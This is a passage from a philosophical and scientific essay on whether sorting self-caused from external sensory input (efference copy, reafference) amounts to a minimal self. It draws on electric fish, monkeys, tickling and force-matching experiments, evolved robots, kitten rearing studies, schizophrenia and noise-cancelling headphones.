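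A simplified version shows why the result is an inverted copy. Let r be the cell's response to the pulse at some delay, and p the contribution of the fibres at the same delay. The cell's total response is r + p. After each discharge the rule changes p by −k(r + p), where k is a small learning rate. Starting from p = 0, the total after n discharges is

(1 − k)ⁿ r

With k = 0.001 and 5 discharges per second, 10 minutes of pairing gives 3,000 discharges and leaves about 5% of the response, so p is about −0.95r. If the experimenter then removes the pulse, r becomes 0 and only p, the negative image, remains. The same rule then shrinks p back towards 0.

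A passing worm does not disturb the learning, because its electric field has no fixed relation to the fish's commands and averages out over thousands of discharges. But the circuit would also learn to cancel an outside event that regularly followed the command. Neurons in the first auditory centre of mice seem to learn in a similar way. Fukutomi and Carlson describe an experiment that paired sounds with licking. Afterwards, these neurons responded less to the paired sounds but still reliably encoded others. Such circuits learn what reliably accompanies an action. The action usually causes it, but not always, as in the regression example.

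Real cells cancel less of the response than the simplified rule does. Dempsey and colleagues found that after 10 to 20 minutes of training at 10 discharges per second, the response kept a median of 34% of its original power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the response kept about 58% of its original amplitude.

They mainly wanted to know whether learning at one discharge rate transfers to others. A foraging fish can jump from a few discharges per second to as many as 60, and at 60 per second about a dozen of the 200-millisecond responses overlap. They controlled the rate by stimulating the command pathway, trained 17 cells only at 10 discharges per second, and tested them at higher rates. They trained another 12 cells at every rate used in the test.

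| Median power remaining after training | 10 per second | 40 per second | 60 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 10 per second only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Trained at all three rates | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The cells cancelled almost as well at rates that were not used in training as at rates that were. An existing computer model of the circuit did not, and after training at 10 per second it cancelled far too much at 60. The model improved when the researchers made its connections drift back towards a baseline, which stops a learning system from fitting its training conditions too closely. If a drift towards zero adds −dp to the rule above, p settles at −kr/(k + d), and some of the response always remains. Cancellation may therefore have to be imperfect for the prediction to work in new conditions.

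The drift explained only part of the difference between the model and the fish. The model also assumed that command signals build up at high discharge rates, but recordings from 28 of the small cells that give rise to the thin fibres showed little or no build-up. Dempsey and colleagues concluded that the command signals change with discharge rate in roughly the way the sensory responses do.

The simpler block in the communication pathway must also adjust as the body changes. Testosterone lengthens the pulse in males of some species, and in other species the pulse lengthens with age. In 2026 Martin Jarzyna and Bruce Carlson treated fish with testosterone and recorded from six brain regions that link the discharge command to electric sensing. Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies* reports that the hormone delayed and lengthened activity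 in one small region, which shifted the timing of everything downstream. Differences due to age and between two related species appeared in the same region. What changes inside its neurons is still unknown.

### Monkeys, and predictions of where things will be

When a monkey turns its head, the balance organs of the inner ear respond much as they do when someone else turns it. At the next stage, in the brainstem, some neurons respond well to the passive movement but do not reliably signal the active one. Fukutomi and Carlson note that experiments did not support the obvious explanation, that a copy of the neck command directly inhibits these neurons.

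Jefferson Roy and Kathleen Cullen proposed instead that the inhibitory signal reaches the neurons only when feedback from the neck matches the feedback predicted from the efference copy. On this account, a neck command would not inhibit the neurons if something held the head still, and neither would a passive turn of the neck. In Kornmüller's experiment with paralysed eye muscles, by contrast, the command had its effect even though no movement followed. The brain evidently does not combine commands and feedback in the same way for every part of the body.

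Cullen's laboratory also tested whether the prediction can change. A load on the monkey's movements changed the effect of its usual command. Neurons in the cerebellum changed their responses gradually over the trials, in step with the monkey's adjustment to the load. The electric fish's circuit similarly adjusts when a new pulse follows the fish's command.

In some predictions, the efference copy changes which part of the visual field a cell responds to instead of reducing its response. Some cells in a monkey's parietal cortex respond to light in one part of the visual field about 70 milliseconds after the light appears there. When researchers placed a light where it would fall in that part of the field only after the monkey's next eye movement, the cells began to respond 80 milliseconds before the eyes moved. Related cells in the frontal cortex shift in the same way, and this shift weakened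 when researchers interrupted a pathway that carries information about upcoming eye movements.

### Touching oneself

Recordings from neurons measure how signals change as they pass through a nervous system, but researchers have to ask people whether self-produced touch also feels different. *Sensory attenuation* is a weaker response to, or feeling of, a stimulus that one has produced oneself. For example, people can hardly tickle themselves.

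In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had people move a robotic handle with the left hand while a second robot moved a piece of foam on the right palm. The foam felt less tickly when it copied the hand's movement without delay than when the robot moved it independently. The researchers then delayed the foam's movement by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or rotated its direction by 30, 60 or 90 degrees. Tickliness ratings rose with delays up to 200 milliseconds and with rotations up to 90 degrees. People were still causing every stroke, so for a touch to feel less tickly, it must also come at the right time and in the right direction.

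Ratings of ticklishness are rather imprecise, and Shergill and colleagues (2003), in *Two eyes for an eye*, measured force instead. A motor pressed on a participant's finger, and the participant tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the other hand. People pressed too hard, as if their own push felt weaker than it was. They were much more accurate when they reproduced the force by controlling the motor with a joystick. In another part of the study, two people took turns pressing on each other's fingers and were told to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by about 38% on each turn, which would more than triple it in four turns.

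The touch seems to feel weaker because the brain predicts it, not because the brain works out afterwards that the two fingers met. In *Attenuation of self-generated tactile sensations is predictive, not postdictive* (Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2006), participants tapped with one finger to produce a tap on the other. On occasional trials, the surface they expected to hit was missing, so the moving finger touched nothing, but the tap on the resting finger still felt weaker.

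People can also learn a new prediction. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, repeatedly exposed participants to a delay between their movement and the resulting touch. Afterwards, delayed touches felt weaker than before and immediate ones felt stronger. This is similar to what Bell saw in the fish, except that the measure was reported intensity instead of spikes.

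None of these experiments measures whether there is a subject of experience. The human participants were having experiences throughout, including in the trials with a delay, a rotation or a joystick, where attenuation shrank or disappeared and the less predictable touch felt stronger or more tickly. The animal experiments can't show whether there was a subject, because a smaller response in an electric fish's neuron would look the same whether or not the fish felt anything.

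### Prediction, expectation or gating?

Researchers disagree about why self-produced touch feels weaker to people. On the forward-model account, the brain uses the motor command to predict a particular touch and attenuates that touch. A rival view is that motor predictions work like any other expectation, so the attenuation depends on how likely the touch is, not on whether an action produced it. Others suspect *gating*, a general reduction in sensitivity to touch during movement that affects self-produced and external touch alike.

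Touch is harder to detect on a moving limb than on a resting one, an effect called gating. But in the force-matching task the resting finger feels less, so gating would have to spread across the body to explain the result. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, measured both gating and the weakening of self-made touch in one experiment by comparing self-made and external touches during movement and at rest. Movement made judgements of both kinds of touch less precise, while self-made touch also felt weaker. The two effects were not correlated across people, which is hard to explain if they share a mechanism.

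Kilteni, Engeler and Ehrsson (2020) tested whether self-generated touch feels weaker because of the motor command or because the person expects the touch, in *Efference Copy Is Necessary for the Attenuation of Self-Generated Touch*. Participants either moved their right index finger themselves or had it moved for them, and both movements triggered a tap on the left index finger. The tap felt weaker only when participants moved the finger themselves. When the finger was moved for them, the tap felt as strong as one that came without any movement, even though they could feel the finger moving and could anticipate the tap. This is good evidence that the attenuation needs a motor command. It doesn't show that people need a motor command to know where a touch came from, because participants judged how strong the tap was, not who or what had caused it.

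The main challenge came from Thomas, Yon, de Lange and Press (2022), in *Action enhances predicted touch*. They argued that in earlier experiments the active finger usually received a touch at the same moment as the resting finger, which could have made the touch on the resting finger seem weaker. When they removed the touch on the active finger, people rated the touch on the resting finger as more intense than external stimulation. In further experiments they varied how likely a given touch was to follow an action, and expected touches felt stronger than unexpected ones. General theories of perception predict this, since they hold that expectation makes a signal easier to detect.

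Job and Kilteni (2023) replied with three preregistered experiments in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*. They traced the apparent enhancement to the comparison condition, in which participants received a touch while holding back a movement. Touch felt weaker in that condition than at true rest, which made self-made touch seem strong by comparison. Self-made touch felt weaker than touch at true rest whether or not the hands made contact.

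This deals with the comparison between action and rest better than with the comparison between expected and unexpected touches. The two findings may be compatible. In a laboratory task, people can learn within an hour that a particular movement usually leads to a particular touch, but pressing one finger against another has had the same result all their lives. The forward model may include only the lifelong kind of link, which would also explain why people judged force accurately with the joystick.

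The electric fish is a reason to doubt that one account explains every case. Its nervous system sends the same command signal to three pathways, where it blocks one response, strengthens another and cancels a third with a learned prediction. If a fish's brain can do all three, the fact that people feel self-caused touch on a finger less strongly is poor evidence about how the brain handles self-caused sounds or sights.

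## Can the distinction be drawn without an efference copy?

Crickets, flies and electric fish all use efference copies to deal with input they cause themselves. Vallortigara's theory of sensation depends on something like the claim that any animal that separates self-caused from outside input must have an efference copy. But Jékely and colleagues argue that animals sensed the effects of their own actions before they evolved circuits to track those actions. Biologists know of no efference copy in jellyfish, comb jellies, sponges or any other animal outside the bilaterians, the large group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates.

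Perhaps these simpler animals do not need an efference copy. A continuous action has much the same effects all the time, so the animal can adapt to them without a signal that the action is under way. Some of these animals may also have efference copies that nobody has found. Jékely and colleagues suggest looking for them near the gravity sensors of jellyfish and the eyes of box jellyfish.

### Bodies that do the sorting

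Researchers often treat reafference as a disturbance that an animal has to remove. Jékely and colleagues treat it as a resource too, since an animal can act to find something out. Even a bacterium does this when it swims and senses whether a chemical is becoming more concentrated.

They divide reafference into two forms. *Translocational* reafference comes from moving relative to the surroundings, as when a swimming fish feels water flow past or a jellyfish tilts itself relative to gravity. *Deformational* reafference comes from a change in the body's own shape, as when a contracting muscle changes the signals of its stretch receptors. Active touch involves both, because a hand exploring a stone bends its fingers and slides its skin over the surface.

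The body-self depends on links between acting and sensing. To have one, an animal needs moving parts, sensors that respond to the movement, and a body shape that makes the response regular enough to use. It does not need an efference copy or a brain. Jékely and colleagues treat the body-self as a matter of degree and allow that animals without neurons can have a partial one.

This idea builds on the view that the first nervous systems coordinated contraction across a sheet of tissue. Keijzer (2015), in *Moving and sensing without input and output*, contrasts this with the usual view that they connected sense organs to muscles. On the coordination view, the simplest nervous system is a diffuse net of many neurons, and moving by contraction also first allowed the body to sense surfaces at its own scale. Keijzer says that both views are hypothetical.

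Sponges have no nervous system, but they pump water through their bodies and filter food from it. Cells near the opening where the water leaves probably sense its flow. When waste clogs the canals, the flow drops, and these cells may then set off a contraction that expels the waste. If pumping is steady, a is constant in the equation s = ba + e, so a change in the reading s must come from something else, such as a blockage (which lowers b) or a current outside (which changes e). The sponge would only have to respond to departures from the usual flow.

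However, sponges adjust how much water they filter according to the current around them, so their pumping is not always steady. A drop in flow could then mean either a blockage or slower pumping. Jékely and colleagues say it is unclear how sponges combine the flow they make with the flow outside.

The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis dumerilii* seems to avoid the problem because of where some of its flow-sensing cells sit. It swims by beating its cilia, which drives water past most of its body, but the water hardly moves at the point on the front of its head where these cells are. In the model, b is close to 0 there, so s is close to e however hard the larva swims, even without an efference copy.

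The evidence that the cells don't respond to the larva's own swimming is indirect. Researchers used fluorescent beads to map the flow around a tethered larva and compared the flow with the positions of the cells. Recording from the cells while a larva swims freely would test the claim directly.

The pattern of input across many receptors can also indicate its cause. When an animal moves forward, the image on its eyes spreads outwards from the point it is heading for, whereas a passing object moves only part of the image. An animal can use this difference to tell its own movement from an object's, but not to tell whether it moved itself or was carried by a gust or a current, because the image spreads in the same way in both cases.

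Jékely and colleagues give an example that does concern the cause, the difference between contracting and being squeezed. Both can shorten the body, but a contracting muscle also pulls on its attachments. An animal with receptors for both length and tension could therefore tell the two apart using only its senses, as the pair of receptors allows in the one-line model.

### Robots that cope without predicting

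A simulation can test whether a system that could predict its own effects will actually do so. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, designed a task for which prediction and subtraction would be a perfect solution, and then let artificial evolution look for one. A simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors had to approach a fixed light and stay near it, under the control of a network of 10 artificial neurons. Each wheel's motor also interfered with the sensor on its own side, so the sensor's reading was

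s′ = 0.5s + 0.5ψ(m)

where s is the response to the light, m is the activity of the motor and ψ(m) is the interference. A network that could predict ψ(m) could subtract its share of the reading and recover the light signal. The network was capable of approximating the interference, and its motor neurons sent signals back to the neurons that would have to do so.

Garner and Egbert first evolved robots without interference. The controllers competed in pairs, and a mutated copy of the better one replaced the worse one. The best robot backed towards the light until the light struck its right sensor, drove forward until it no longer detected the light, and repeated this. Garner and Egbert then evolved the population it came from further, with three kinds of interference.

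In one version, the interference was almost zero until a motor passed half power, and then rose steeply to its maximum. The evolved robot kept its left motor below that threshold, at a median of 38% of full power, compared with 82% in its ancestor. This made it slower, although the scoring rewarded speed and a robot that subtracted the interference could have stayed fast. From some starting positions, the robot circled the light with its undisturbed left sensor facing inwards. Its right motor ran fast, but disturbed only the sensor that faced away.

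Another version made the interference equal to the square of the motor's activity, so any movement caused interference. The robot's right motor now surged just when the light struck the right sensor, so the interference strengthened a signal already there. The robot came to depend on this. When Garner and Egbert removed the interference, the robot reached the light from only 2 of 12 starting positions and stayed near it in only one of those cases.

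In the last version, the interference rose and fell in waves even when the motor ran steadily, and the waves came faster when the motor worked harder. But light usually stayed on the sensor for much longer than a wave lasted. The sensor neurons evolved so that their output stayed at its maximum throughout a wave only if light was also present. The robot also ran its motors harder, which shortened the waves, and circled the light more slowly, which lengthened its exposure to the light. However, it could miss a flash brief enough to coincide with the peak of a wave.

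These robots show that coping with self-caused input does not always require predicting it, but they do not show that prediction is a worse solution. All three populations started from the same successful ancestor, and adjusting that ancestor's behaviour may have been easier to evolve than prediction. The robots may also have made some use of signals from their motor neurons, since those connections were still in place, and cutting them would test this directly. Garner and Egbert accept that a system may need an internal model when self-caused and external input are identical, but point out that a moving body can often make them differ.

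### Is the remainder only an error signal?

In *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory* (2010), William T. Powers uses control theory to criticise the efference copy model itself. Von Holst had noticed that a fish can hold itself vertically or on its side, and that it returns to that unusual posture, rather than its normal one, when disturbed. In von Holst's model, the brain compares the efference copy with the reafference and sends the difference upwards, where it indicates an outside event. Powers argues that von Holst came close to inventing control theory but sent the difference to the wrong place. On Powers's account, it is an ordinary error signal that goes out to the muscles. The command is like a thermostat's setting, and the error signal is like the gap between that setting and the room's temperature.

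As an invented example of such a loop, suppose the setting r is 10, b = 1 and the action is a = 9(r − s). If nothing happens outside, the action is 9, the reading s is 9 and the error is 1. If an outside event then adds 5, the action falls to 4.5 and the reading rises only to 9.5. The loop resists most of the disturbance without identifying its cause, which is all a fish needs to keep its posture.

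But the error does not measure the outside event. If the setting is 15 and the outside event is again 5, the action is 9 and the error is 1, just as with a setting of 10 and no outside event. So if Powers is right about the remainder, a fish could hold its posture without separating self-caused input from outside input.

His account fits some cases much better than others, and it has trouble with the electric fish. A feedback loop works by changing the action, but the fish's receptors keep responding after the pulse is over, so no correction to the pulse could remove the response. The fish's negative image also contains a learned copy of one particular pulse, which an error signal in a loop with a fixed setting would not.

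A control theorist could reply that the setting can change over time, in a learned pattern that matches the expected input. That would work, but the loop would then contain a forward model.

### Coping and telling apart

An animal or robot can behave well despite sensory input caused by its own actions without distinguishing that input from input with an outside cause. To test whether it makes the distinction, one could produce the same sensory input in both ways and check whether its behaviour or internal activity differs.

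The feedback loop fails this test because its action depends only on the setting and the reading. A jellyfish that used its gravity sensors only to right itself would fail too, since it would respond in the same way whether its own swimming or a wave had tilted it. Jékely and colleagues note that gravity sensing works without the distinction. They think that drawing it could allow finer control but would need a form of efference copy. The robot with the squared interference sometimes fails as well. In one of its orbits, light on the left sensor and interference from its own motors both make it turn towards the light.

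The robot with the waves does better, because its sensor neurons respond differently to light and to interference. It tells the two apart by how long they last, so it would probably mistake a fast enough flicker from outside for its own interference. The sorting can still be real, because an efference copy can be fooled too, by an outside event that reliably follows the electric fish's command.

The *Platynereis* larva is harder to classify. If its head sensors receive almost no self-caused flow, the test cannot be run on them, because only outside flow can produce a strong reading. One could say that the larva has separated outside flow from its own, or that it has avoided having to. It responds selectively to outside events, but it does not treat two kinds of input differently unless it compares these cells with sensors elsewhere on its body. Jékely and colleagues say that adding an efference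 copy actively marks the difference between self and other, and so gives the animal a richer kind of self.

### Could a passive observer learn the distinction?

A creature that never acts has no reafference to sort. It might still learn, by watching, what it would need to know if it began to act. An experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) seems at first to show that this is impossible. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both received equivalent visual stimulation, but only one produced it by walking. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so.

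A general reluctance to move, caused by passive transport, cannot explain why the passengers failed. In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested this explanation by letting kittens see with one eye while they walked and with the other while they were carried. The same kitten succeeded on the cliff when it used the eye that had been open during walking and failed when it used the other.

Attention could still explain the original result, since a kitten may take less interest in what it sees when it is being carried. Richard Walk and colleagues (1988) studied kittens that could not walk around but had something to attend to. Some watched toy cars race round a track, and others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups could perceive depth on the visual cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them could not. The go-cart kittens had some control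 over their movement, but those that watched toy cars had none. Other researchers also had difficulty replicating the original result.

Studies of adults have also had mixed results. Held's group found that people who looked through prisms that shifted their view learned to correct for the shift when they moved themselves, but not when an experimenter moved them. Some later studies found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few found correction without any movement. By the late 1970s, many researchers thought that active movement helps people learn to correct for the shift but isn't essential.

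Even a perfect replication of the kitten experiment would not settle whether a passive observer could learn to separate self-caused from outside input, because the visual cliff tests depth perception. Besides differing in whether they walked, the two kittens also received different kinds of input. The scene's movement was reafference for the kitten that walked and exafference for its passenger, so the passenger had no examples of the effects of its own walking.

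In the regression from the one-line model, the slope is undefined if the animal never acts, because its actions then have no variance. More records do not help if they cover only what the animal itself senses while it does nothing.

But a passive learner could use records of another agent. A computer given a log of a robot's motor commands and camera readings could estimate b as well as the robot could from the same log, without moving anything itself. It could not order exploratory movements to correct a misleading estimate, so the log would have to contain such movements already. A new robot of the same build could then start with the computer's estimate, much as an animal might inherit one.

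Moments of inaction are also useful, because what an agent senses while motionless comes from outside. In *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, Wilkins and Stathis develop a framework for artificial agents to separate self-caused from external effects, and argue that AI research rarely makes this distinction explicit. As the title suggests, doing nothing can provide a baseline. If outside events continue in the same way whether or not the agent acts, the difference between what it senses when acting and when doing nothing is the effect of the action. This comparison is meaningful only if the agent can act, but someone else could make it from the agent's records.

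### Which form of step 1 survives

An efference copy is strictly necessary only when self-caused and outside events would affect every receptor in the same way, including those in the muscles, and nothing else about the situation reveals the cause. Only a signal from inside the nervous system could then distinguish them. Such cases may be rare in an animal with many senses, but an efference copy is useful much more often because it can arrive before the feedback from a movement.

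The full loop is not strictly necessary either. The clockwork camera does without it, and a larva's flow sensors can respond mainly to outside flow without the larva changing how it processes their signals. Only a weaker version of step 1 holds, which is that a system can separate its own effects from outside ones only if something about it fits the way its actions affect its senses. That something could be a learned prediction, a set of receptors, the timing of its movements or the shape of its body. The fit may come from the system's own experience, from evolution or from someone else's records.

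With this version of step 1, the argument no longer implies that sentience requires bidirectional sensorimotor feedback. A defender could restore the full loop by requiring that the animal use the sorted input to guide what it does next. This requirement is reasonable for a creature with a body-self, but it adds a condition on what counts as a self, which the defender would have to justify in step 2.

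## Does sorting self-caused from outside input amount to having a self?

Step 2 of the argument is that separating self-caused from outside input constitutes a minimal self. This supports the conclusion about sentience only if a minimal self requires the separation, but most of the case for step 2 instead supports the claim that the separation is enough to produce a minimal self.

### The "I" that perceives and acts

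*Specifying the self for cognitive neuroscience* (Christoff, Cosmelli and colleagues, 2011) starts from William James's distinction between the "Me" and the "I". The Me is the self as something a person can attend to, such as her own face in a photograph. The I is the self that perceives and acts. Christoff and colleagues complain that brain-imaging research has mostly studied the Me, for example by asking people to assess their own personalities.

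Christoff and colleagues hold that a nervous system "implicitly specifies the self" as subject and agent when it separates reafference from exafference by relating motor commands to their sensory results. The specification is implicit because nothing in the process has to represent the self. When a person bites a lemon, for example, her experience has a content (acidity), a sense through which it comes (taste) and a perspective (she is the one tasting it). They hold that relating the bite to the taste gives the experience its perspective.

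Christoff and colleagues extend the distinction between self-caused and outside input to mental effort. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, naming the colour of the ink is harder than usual. On one model, part of the brain detects the conflict between the word and the colour, and another part adjusts attention to reduce it. They propose that the brain could distinguish this self-caused reduction from changes in the stimulus, and so specify the self as the one making the effort.

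In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Evan Thompson, one of the four researchers, gives the example of a person grasping a bottle. The bottle seems separate from her, but she experiences the feeling of grasping as her own, without having to work out whose it is. Thompson thinks a scientific account must explain this pre-reflective awareness as well as the control of movement.

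The lemon example does not show that sorting input by its cause amounts to having a self. If someone lets a drop of lemon juice fall on the tongue of a person lying still, the taste is exafferent, because no action of hers caused it, but it is as much her experience as the taste of a lemon she has bitten. Similarly, she feels the pain in her toe whether she stubs it or someone steps on it. Sorting by cause divides her own experiences into two groups, but it does not separate them from anyone else's.

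A defender could reply that the perspective comes from having the loop, not from matching each input to a command. Outside events would then appear from the point of view that the loop sets up. This position is better, but it gives up the simple explanation that an experience is someone's own because her action caused it. Christoff and colleagues also leave open whether some conscious processes specify no self, so their model doesn't commit them to saying that every experience depends on the sorting.

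### Causing a movement and undergoing it

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of being the cause of a movement or thought. The *sense of ownership* is the feeling that a body part or experience is one's own. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary action, but Gallagher points out in *Philosophical conceptions of the self* that in involuntary movement people feel ownership without agency. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels her own arm rise but doesn't feel that she is raising it.

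According to the *comparator account* of the sense of agency, a movement feels like one's own doing when its result matches the prediction made from the motor command. Gallagher describes a version with two comparisons. A match between the efference copy and the person's intention, before any feedback arrives, gives a sense of agency. A match between the intention and the actual feedback gives a sense of ownership.

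The second comparison cannot fully explain ownership, because the doctor's patient had no intention for the feedback to match. Gallagher also says that feedback can produce a sense of ownership when the forward model fails, which fits her case better. De Haan and de Bruin (2010), in *Reconstructing the minimal self*, argue that he separates the feelings of agency and ownership too sharply, because the two influence each other and can blend in various proportions.

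### Patients who disown their actions

Some people with schizophrenia have *delusions of control*, the belief that someone or something else is controlling their movements. Frith (2005), in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, quotes a patient who said, "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The patient still called them "my fingers", so the sense of ownership seems to have survived the loss of agency.

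In Frith's explanation, the prediction that normally weakens self-caused sensations fails. An active movement then feels as vivid as a passive one, so the person does not feel in control of it.

In 2005 Shergill and colleagues looked for such a failure with their force-matching task, in which people reproduce a force on one finger by pressing on it with another or by using a joystick. They tested 20 patients with schizophrenia and 20 healthy volunteers, and excluded one person from each group whose responses did not follow the target forces.

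Both groups pressed too hard with the finger, but the patients were more accurate. The excess made up 43.5% of the force applied by the healthy volunteers and 27.5% of the force applied by the patients. For a target of 1 newton, this corresponds to about 1.8 newtons for the volunteers and 1.4 newtons for the patients. The groups did not differ significantly with the joystick, so a general difference in judging force does not explain the patients' greater accuracy with the finger.

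The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.04), but the groups were small and all but one of the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs. The attenuation did not vary with the dose, and a later result also makes medication a less likely explanation for the difference. In *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation*, Asimakidou, Job and Kilteni (2022) tested 100 healthy people and found less attenuation in those with more of the traits that resemble the hallucinations and delusions of schizophrenia.

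It is less certain that the patients' predictions were at fault. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* describes an alternative in which the brain gives too much weight to incoming sensory information. This would also make it harder to distinguish self-caused sensations from outside ones.

On either explanation, the patients felt the touch and could judge its strength. The experiment gives no sign that weaker attenuation made them any less the subjects of what they felt. If anything, their own touch felt stronger. But the experiment can't show what would happen to a person who couldn't sort self-caused from outside input at all, because the patients still attenuated the touch to some degree.

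Other evidence suggests that much of the patients' sorting still works. Frith reports that when they pick up an object, they adjust their grip in advance as other people do, which requires a prediction. In another experiment, participants drew circles while a screen showed a distorted version of their movements. Patients with hallucinations or delusions were worse at noticing the distortion, but their hands corrected for it normally. Their motor systems apparently still registered them as the source of their movements, so this registration may continue in a person with delusions of control even when the sense of agency fails.

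A failed prediction also doesn't by itself lead people to think someone else caused their movement. Damage to the parietal lobe can impair predictions about movement, but patients with this damage do not report delusions of control. In *anarchic hand*, which can follow damage to other parts of the brain, a hand grabs doorknobs or scribbles with a pencil against the person's will. The person usually thinks something is wrong with the hand and tries to hold it back.

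| Case | Person intends the movement | Person feels in control | Person thinks another agent is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reaching | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arm lifted by a doctor | No | No | Yes, correctly |
| Anarchic hand | No | No | Usually not |
| Delusion of control | Yes | No | Yes, wrongly |

Frith suggests that people with delusions of control also have an exaggerated impression that *some* agent is at work. His evidence comes from judgements of time. When a person presses a button that causes a tone, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they were. The same happens when she watches someone else press the button, but not when a machine presses it. The effect therefore depends on there being an agent, but not on who the agent is. Preliminary results showed a larger effect in people with schizophrenia. If they sense an agent strongly but don't feel in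 control themselves, they may conclude that the agent is someone else.

### Thoughts that seem to belong to someone else

In *thought insertion*, a person experiences some thoughts as having been put into their mind by someone else. Gallagher quotes a patient who attributed thoughts such as "Kill God" to a man called Chris, saying, "They're his thoughts." But she also said that they came into her own mind, and she could report what they were. On the most common reading, she had lost the sense of having produced the thoughts but was still the one who had them.

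The philosopher John Campbell has suggested that such cases are exceptions to a rule about the word "I". Someone who says "I think it is raining" may be wrong about the rain, but it seems impossible for her to be wrong about who is thinking. The patient appears to make this mistake. But if she is wrong only about who produced the thought, she has not misidentified who is experiencing it, and the rule still holds for the subject of experience.

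Not everyone accepts that reading. *I Me Mine* contrasts it with a simpler account, on which patients lack a sense of owning their thoughts. It also considers whether an experience can be present to a self-aware person without feeling like hers. One of Frith's patients denied being unhappy and said, "they are injecting unhappiness into my brain." This could be a claim about where the unhappiness came from or a denial that the feeling was the patient's own. Even on the second interpretation, the patient knew about and complained of an unpleasant feeling. This would be a case of feeling without a sense of ownership, which is a bigger problem for step 4 than for step 2.

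The comparator account also fits thoughts less well than movements. A command to raise an arm differs from the sensation of the arm rising, so the brain can predict the sensation from the command and compare the prediction with the actual sensation. Thinking has no clear equivalent of the command, because an intention to think a particular thought would already contain the thought. Frith himself later doubted that comparators could account for thought insertion.

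### Headphones that sort their inputs

Noise-cancelling headphones can meet every requirement of step 1. In one common design, a microphone inside each earcup picks up sound from the loudspeaker and noise from outside. In the equation s = ba + e, a is the loudspeaker signal, b is its path to the microphone and e is the outside noise. The circuit subtracts its estimate of ba and plays an inverted version of what is left, which cancels much of the noise. It uses a copy of its own output, a forward model and a comparator, and its input affects its next output.

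Hardly anyone thinks headphones are subjects of experience. If they are not, sorting self-caused from outside input is not enough to produce a minimal self. A defender can still claim that a minimal self *requires* such sorting, but then needs another explanation of how subjects arise.

Defining a system's self as whatever it controls would include too much. *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self* (2021) points out that moving the eyes shifts the whole image on the retina, so by that definition everything a person can see would be part of her. A robot can also detect that it controls its reflection in a mirror without having developed a self. The paper proposes that agents also need private signals, such as touch and the sense of limb position, which only their own bodies can cause. These signals may help explain why a hand feels like one's own, but engineers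 can give a robot touch and joint sensors too.

The headphones example also raises the question of whether a comparator labels anything as self-caused. *Fractured Phenomenologies* favours a "filter model" of sensory cancellation. A filter can remove expected input without marking it as the system's own. For example, the electric fish's negative image helps the fish detect prey, but the process need not involve a feeling that the cancelled input is "mine".

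### Life without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, makes many of the brain's predictions about the effects of movement, as it did in the monkeys that adjusted to a load. Yet doctors have described people born with almost no cerebellum. They tend to have poor balance, clumsy movements and slurred speech, but they are awake and can talk about what they experience.

This objection could weaken the argument more than the headphones do, because it concerns whether sorting is necessary. But it succeeds only if these people no longer sort their inputs. Other parts of the brain also use efference copies, including the parietal and frontal areas that anticipate eye movements. A deteriorating cerebellum may also work better than its appearance suggests. *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults* used force matching as one of its tests and,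 as its title indicates, found that functions can survive structural decline.

The objection does show that a person can be a subject without the normal cerebellar mechanisms for prediction. To refute step 2, researchers would have to find a conscious person who could not separate self-caused from outside input by any means. This would be very hard to establish because there are so many means, including the arrangement of receptors and the pattern of input across them.

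### Does the sorting presuppose a subject?

A system that sorts its inputs treats some of them as caused by itself, which may seem to assume the self that the sorting was supposed to create. This assumption is harmless in the headphones, where "itself" refers only to whatever the wiring connects to the loudspeaker to drive it. The reasoning becomes circular when "caused by this system" is supposed to become "mine" in the sense in which a pain is mine, because a label could mean that only to a subject who already existed.

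The philosopher Dan Zahavi, by contrast, holds that an experience has a first-personal character, or "mineness", from the start, so nobody has to identify it as her own. *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* describes him as claiming that mineness accompanies every experience and is a condition of having any. *Self and brain*, a letter that discusses Christoff and colleagues, similarly suggests that a more basic subjectivity may come before sensorimotor and homeostatic functions.

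If Zahavi is right, anything that feels pain has a minimal self, which supports steps 3 and 4. But step 2 loses its support, because a minimal self would then be an aspect of experience as such. Saying that a minimal self requires sorting self-caused from outside input would amount to saying that all experience requires it, which the defender was supposed to argue for rather than assume.

Zahavi's view also has a difficulty, because many psychiatrists and philosophers describe schizophrenia as a disturbance of the minimal self. *The future of phenomenological psychopathology* reports an objection by Feyaerts, Nelson and Sass that the minimal self cannot be both a universal feature of consciousness and the thing distinctively disturbed in schizophrenia. *They have taken out my spinal cord* describes the minimal self both as a precondition of experience and as something that can vary in strength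 or even disappear.

One solution is to separate two things the term covers. The first is that an experience is present to someone, which must be true for as long as the experience lasts. The second is a feeling that the experience is one's own, which could weaken. Thought insertion and delusions of control would affect the second. However, *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* questions whether people can find the supposed pre-reflective mineness by reflecting on their experience. If they can't, it is hard to check whether it was ever there. *Self-defense*, a reply to critics of the idea, holds that the sense of ownership is intrinsic to experience rather than an added quality. This would explain why nobody finds it separately, but it makes the claim harder to test.

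### What could be missing from the headphones?

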